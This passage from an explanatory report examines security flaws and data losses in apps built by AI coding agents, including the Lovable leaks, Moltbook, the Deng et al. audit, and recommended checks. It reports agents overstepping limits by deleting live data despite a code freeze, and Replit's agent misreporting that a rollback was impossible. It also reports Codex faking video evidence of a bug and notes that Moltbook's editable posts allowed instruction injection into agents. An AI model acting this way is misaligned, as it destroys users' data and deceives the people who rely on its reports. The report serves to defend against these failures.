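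|---|---|---|---|
| Ana opens "My bookings" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ana asks for every booking | 800 | 800 | 2 |
| A stranger who hasn't logged in asks for every booking | 800 | 0 | 0 |

A demonstration covers only Ana's normal visit, where all three versions give the same result. The salon's owner would probably click through the same page and see nothing wrong. To find the leak, somebody has to send a request that the app never sends.

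Row-level security is also easy to leave out because it is off for a new table until someone turns it on, as Ganglani explains in *Lovable AI Data Leak* (2026). Cornelißen reports in *Lovable-Apps* (2026) that Supabase has tightened the default settings for new projects, but existing tables keep their old permissions.

### Lovable apps in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Matt Palmer examined Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. Palmer worked for Replit, a rival app builder. When he changed one of the site's requests, the database returned the email addresses of about 500 users. His *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reports that he and a colleague then ran a script on the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. In 170 of them, about 10%, the script retrieved data that the database's access rules should have protected. Some of these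 databases held phone numbers, payment details or secret keys for other services. The script didn't log in or look beyond the home page, so it may have missed other leaks.

According to Palmer, Lovable first denied the problem on Twitter, then confirmed receiving his email but never answered it. A month later it released a security scan, which checked whether a table had any row rules but not whether those rules were correct. The salon's site would have passed this scan with a rule that let any logged-in customer read all 800 bookings.

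In May, Palmer went back to Linkable and found that its rules worked for logged-in users, but he could bypass them by removing the login from the request. He could also add records, including one that marked his account as paid. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the US government's entry on the flaw, Lovable disputes it because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data.

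Palmer and his colleague suspected that many owners didn't understand the row settings or know that their apps exposed anything. They didn't interview the owners, though, and Palmer's account doesn't connect the mistakes to Lovable's advertising. A Lovable employee maintained Linkable, so the problem wasn't limited to beginners who had believed the advertising.

In 2026, Crissy Field, a Hamburg security firm working with the newspaper Handelsblatt, found the same pattern on a larger scale in Lovable apps it collected from Common Crawl, a public web archive. The first four figures below come from Cornelißen's summary of the research and the last from Ganglani's.

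| Apps | Number |
|---|---|
| Lovable apps in the archive | 159,041 |
| Used Supabase | 34,545 |
| Sent database records to visitors who hadn't logged in | 24,664 |
| Those records included email addresses | 7,403 |
| A classifier flagged them as exposing sensitive data | about 4,000 |

Sending records to strangers can be normal. A salon, for example, wants everyone to see its price list. Some of the email addresses were public contact details or test data. The 4,000 flagged apps, about 16% of those that sent records, are more worrying. The exposed data included more than 200,000 chat messages from a forum and over 1,000 records with passport numbers. Crissy Field sells security checks, and its sample doesn't represent all Lovable apps. But it counted only the records it retrieved, so the leaks may be larger.

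Lovable called this an industry-wide problem, and its documentation makes users responsible for checking that their apps are secure enough. An owner in the European Union may have to report a leak of personal data to the authorities within 72 hours of learning about it. As in 2025, the research covers what the apps exposed but not what their owners had expected, so any link to marketing is an inference.

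Other app builders have had similar trouble, sometimes because of their default settings. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive company data. Some of the tools made an app public unless its owner changed a setting. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026) described more than 35,000 apps, made with the coding agent Grok Build, that anyone could open without signing in and that later went offline. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking*, also blamed default options. Reviewing an app's code may not reveal this fault, but its owner could find it by opening the link in a browser that isn't logged in.

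Owners can't check everything themselves. In April 2026 a flaw in Lovable's platform exposed chat histories, source code and customer records from thousands of projects, according to OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026). Customers couldn't have found or fixed the flaw by testing their own apps, however carefully they did it. Lovable denied that there had been a data breach.

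### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and chat, attracted a lot of attention in January 2026. Its founder wrote on X, "I didn't write a single line of code", and said AI had turned a vision for the architecture into a working site. On 31 January, Wiz's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found the database's public key within minutes.

The database had no rules limiting who could read or change its rows, so Wiz could read 1.5 million keys that controlled the agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained passwords for other services. Wiz could also edit any post. An attacker could have used this to plant instructions for the thousands of agents that read the site. Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher, independently found the same fault.

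Moltbook's team responded quickly to Wiz's report but needed four rounds of fixes. Anyone could still read private messages after the first round and rewrite posts after the second. Wiz then found another table with 29,631 email addresses. The team closed the last gap just under three hours after the report. Checking only that the original leak was gone would have missed the others.

The founder's post shows that AI wrote the code, but not that the founder thought the AI had also checked the site's security, or that advertising had led the founder to think so. Wiz traces the leak to a single database setting that nobody had reviewed carefully, and suggests that AI tools should turn on row-level security by default.

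### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 Replit's agent deleted the live database of executive contacts from an app that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. According to a press report reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days and had already told it to make no further changes during a "code freeze".

Replit's agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore an earlier version. But Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked, in posts reproduced by LatestLY. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback includes database changes. A user who accepted the agent's answer could have given up on recoverable data.

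Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Fortune (2025) reported that the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything. NDTV reported that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

Lemkin assumed the agent would obey the freeze, but the agent still had enough access to break it. The press report's warning that vibe coders might overestimate what agents can do is the journalist's interpretation. Lemkin wrote that he understood Replit was a tool "with flaws like every tool". He expected it to follow a direct order, which is much less than expecting finished software from one prompt.

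Newer models have caused similar accidents. In April 2026 an agent running in Cursor with Claude Opus erased three months of customer data at PocketOS in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor and Claude, while many people online blamed him (Baba Aissa, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, 2026). In July Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, 2026).

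*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) covers two more cases. In September a user told Claude Code to modify only a test copy of a project. Because of a junction, a Windows link that makes one folder lead to another, the agent misread where the copy ended and deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds. In November William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Baude recovered them because Dropbox had kept old versions that Claude couldn't reach.

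Nobody knows how common these accidents are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security vendor Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker, but calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks that went well. The developer complaints that Tang and colleagues collected hardly ever involved lasting damage, which suggests that such accidents are rare in ordinary coding sessions, although a single one can ruin a small company.

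### How many agent-built apps have security flaws

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) made the most thorough measurement so far in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They searched GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project's files, then removed projects that were very small, very large or poorly documented. They kept a project only if an agent had started it, made at least 90% of its saved changes and written at least 90% of its lines. This left 9,041 applications, including 984 web apps that were online. The researchers chose 200 of those web apps at random.

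Finding and confirming the flaws took several steps:

1. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each audited every app twice, using two different sets of security instructions.
2. The researchers merged duplicate reports, which left 2,125 suspected flaws.
3. Another agent traced each suspected flaw through the code and tried a harmless attack on the live app. This reduced the list to 1,287.
4. Two of the researchers examined each remaining flaw separately. They confirmed 1,186.

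The researchers found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 apps (91%) and rated about two-thirds of the flaws as high or critical severity. In 64% of the apps, someone could see or do something the app should have prevented, as with the salon's missing row rules. Smaller apps had fewer flaws in total but more per thousand lines, so a short program isn't necessarily safe.

Deng and colleagues selected apps by who had written the code, so some owners may have reviewed theirs before publishing. All the apps were open source, and many may hold little data worth stealing. But they were working apps on the public internet, and the researchers confirmed that the flaws were exploitable.

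Fifty-five percent of the flaws broke a security rule that the app needed but the user hadn't stated. Another 15% came from code that the agent had designed for a demonstration. One app, for example, stored secret login tokens in the browser in a form that anyone could decode, with a comment in the code that this was suitable for a demo. In a different app, the agent had left a note to add the password check later, and nobody added it. The login page accepted any password, so a user who tested it with the correct one would not have noticed the fault.

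The researchers also tested whether newer models would repeat these mistakes. They chose 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature. They ran every setup three times per flaw, for a total of 210 runs per setup.

| Setup | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a short prompt | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model | 39.5% |
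| GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model | 26.2% |
| Terra, told that the code must be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Terra with added security instructions in its harness | 11.9% |
| Terra, told to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Terra with a detailed technical prompt | 45.7% |

Every task was one on which an agent had already gone wrong, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary work. The comparison between setups is more informative. Adding a few words to ask for production-ready code more than halved the number of flaws. Asking the agent to review its changes prevented the flaw in only four more runs out of 210, which could easily be chance.

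The detailed prompt did the most harm. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' logs that technical instructions made the agents follow the request more literally and use less of their own judgement about security. A longer specification can therefore make the code less secure if it covers how to build a feature but not how to protect it.

In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent had recognised the risk but left the insecure code in place, often with a warning or recommendation. Users could fix some of these faults with little effort by acting on such warnings. The test didn't include GPT-6 or Claude Fable, which may do better, but Sol did no better than Terra.

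### Are people's apps any safer?

Deng and colleagues didn't audit any apps written by people. They cite figures from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes web security guidance, which found access control problems in 3.74% of the applications in its data. OWASP's figures come from different kinds of applications and different detection methods, and Deng and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the agents' 64%, which is about 17 times as high. Four AI audits and a live attack will find flaws in anyone's code that a routine scan misses.

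A fair comparison would audit human-written apps of a similar size and age in the same way. The small experiments with early coding assistants had conflicting results, so they can't replace that comparison. The available evidence supports the claim that agent-built apps often have serious flaws, but not that they have more of them than a hurried programmer's app would.

Surveys of outages are even weaker evidence. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 engineering leaders by Undo, the debugging company whose findings on review also appeared in InfoQ. Of those leaders, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. Undo has a commercial interest in a high figure, and the survey relies on the leaders' own judgement of what caused each incident.

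The figure would be hard to interpret even if it came from a neutral source. Suppose one in a thousand agent-written changes causes an incident. A large company that makes 2,000 agent-written changes in six months would then have an 86% chance of at least one incident. A survey would have to compare incidents per change for agents and for people to show whether agents make software less reliable.

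### Choosing checks for the likely faults

No single check would have prevented all the failures above. The table matches some of them, along with faults from the billing program and the salon's site, to the checks most likely to help.

| Fault | Useful check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Charges drift to the 28th of the month | Acceptance tests written with someone who knows the rule | Rules nobody wrote down |
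| A table has no row rules | Automatic security scan | Rules that exist but are too loose |
| Any customer can read every booking | A test from a second customer's account | Tables the tester didn't try |
| The login accepts any password | Another agent or a programmer who reads the code | Settings outside the code |
| A fault appears only with real customers | Staged release | Rare, slow or invisible faults |
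| An agent deletes live data | Limited permissions, plus backups | Data the agent is still allowed to change |

#### Acceptance tests

Written acceptance tests helped the agents in Liang and colleagues' study, but the tests have to be good. Luu, a programmer who uses agents heavily, reports in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that programmers who care about testing find little value in the tests agents write by default. Luu prefers randomised testing, in which a program generates many inputs and checks that a stated rule holds for all of them.

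For the billing program, the rule would be that every charge falls on the day of the month the customer joined, or on the last day of a shorter month. The test would choose random joining dates and check the next twelve charges for each. In a normal year, 29 of the 365 dates fall on the 29th, 30th or 31st, and the agent's code gets all of those wrong by the following March, except the 29th when February has 29 days. A hundred random dates would almost certainly include at least one of these. The owner still has to state the rule, but doesn't have to guess which dates will cause trouble.

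Luu goes further and argues that good enough testing can replace human review of code. At Centaur, a chip company where Luu worked, about 20 designers and 20 test engineers kept around 1,000 machines running tests. They didn't review code by default, and shipped fewer than one serious user-visible bug a year. This is a strong argument against the view that someone must read every line, but the approach was expensive because half the engineers worked on tests. Luu has since used the method on many kinds of software and reports that it worked every time, though this is one practitioner's experience.

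#### Security scans and second agents

Automatic scans have improved since Palmer's complaint, but they still depend partly on the user. According to Cornelißen, Lovable now runs a quick scan for missing row rules whenever someone publishes an app. A more thorough scan runs only if the owner starts it, and Lovable warns that neither scan guarantees complete security. A scan can detect that an app lets customers cancel one another's appointments, but it may not show whether the salon intended that.

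A second agent can look for a wider range of faults. Deng and colleagues' audits took an average of about 39 minutes and 14 million tokens per app, and found around six confirmed flaws in each. Claude Code was one of the auditing agents, although it had also written many of the apps. Evidently, a separate security run can find problems that the same product misses while building. The audit also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a test application.

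The disadvantage is false alarms. Only 56% of the suspected flaws passed the whole process, so an owner who sent every warning to a programmer would pay for many pointless investigations. Human reviewers rejected only 8% of the flaws that remained after another agent had tried to exploit each one. Luu also found that having independent agents recheck a reported bug substantially reduced false alarms.

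A reviewing agent can still produce misleading evidence. In 2025 Luu asked OpenAI's Codex to prove which change had introduced a bug, and it made a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing afterwards. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and discovered that Codex had recorded the video in an artificial browser environment it had set up to fake the result. Checks should therefore run on the real app, outside the control of the agent under review.

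#### Human review of the risky parts

A human expert may add less than expected to a search for common security holes. Two outside security researchers examined 20 of the apps without seeing the agents' reports, and everything they found was already on the list. Because the sample was only 20 apps, the agents could still be missing up to about 15% of flaws. Even so, the researchers' result is a reason to use agents for the first search and save a programmer's time for the parts where a mistake would be serious.

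On the salon's site, those parts are the code that decides who can see a booking, takes payments and deletes records. The programmer needs the owner's help, because only the owner can say whether a stylist should see another stylist's customers. An owner who can't afford a programmer can still create two customer accounts and try to open one account's booking from the other. That test catches mistakes in the site's ordinary pages, but not a leak that appears only when someone edits a request.

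#### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives new software to a few customers first and watches for problems. Luu recommends it as a source of feedback for agents, but doesn't report how many faults it catches. Its usefulness depends on the fault. If the billing company moves 100 of its 10,000 customers to the new program, about eight of them will have joined late enough in the month to get a wrong charge date. If the trial lasts until March, the company can correct those eight bills instead of about 800.

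A staged release would probably miss a rarer fault, such as charging customers again after staff had billed them by hand during the crash. That fault affects only the customers who joined on 31 January, about 27 of the 10,000, and a random group of 100 would include any of them only about a quarter of the time. The company would do better to put a few of them in the first group deliberately. Staged release helps even less with a leak, because the customers whose data is exposed see nothing unusual.

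#### Limited permissions and backups

Deletions are the easiest of these failures to contain. The agent can work on a copy of the data, on a separate machine or in a container like the ones Carlini used, with a login that can't change the live database. Lemkin's freeze and the September user's instruction to touch only the test copy were clear, but nothing technical enforced them. Using a copy on the same computer wasn't enough either, because the junction led outside the copy.

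Some jobs do need live access, such as moving the salon's old bookings into the new site. The agent can write the program for this and test it on a copy, and the owner can back up the real calendar before anyone runs the program on it. The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it, as Baude's was, and somebody should try restoring it before relying on it.

Backups need protection too. In one of the apps that Deng and colleagues audited, the agent had saved copies of the database among the project's files, and the owner published them on GitHub along with the code. The backups contained users' names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. The owner could later delete the files from GitHub, but not any copies that strangers had already made.
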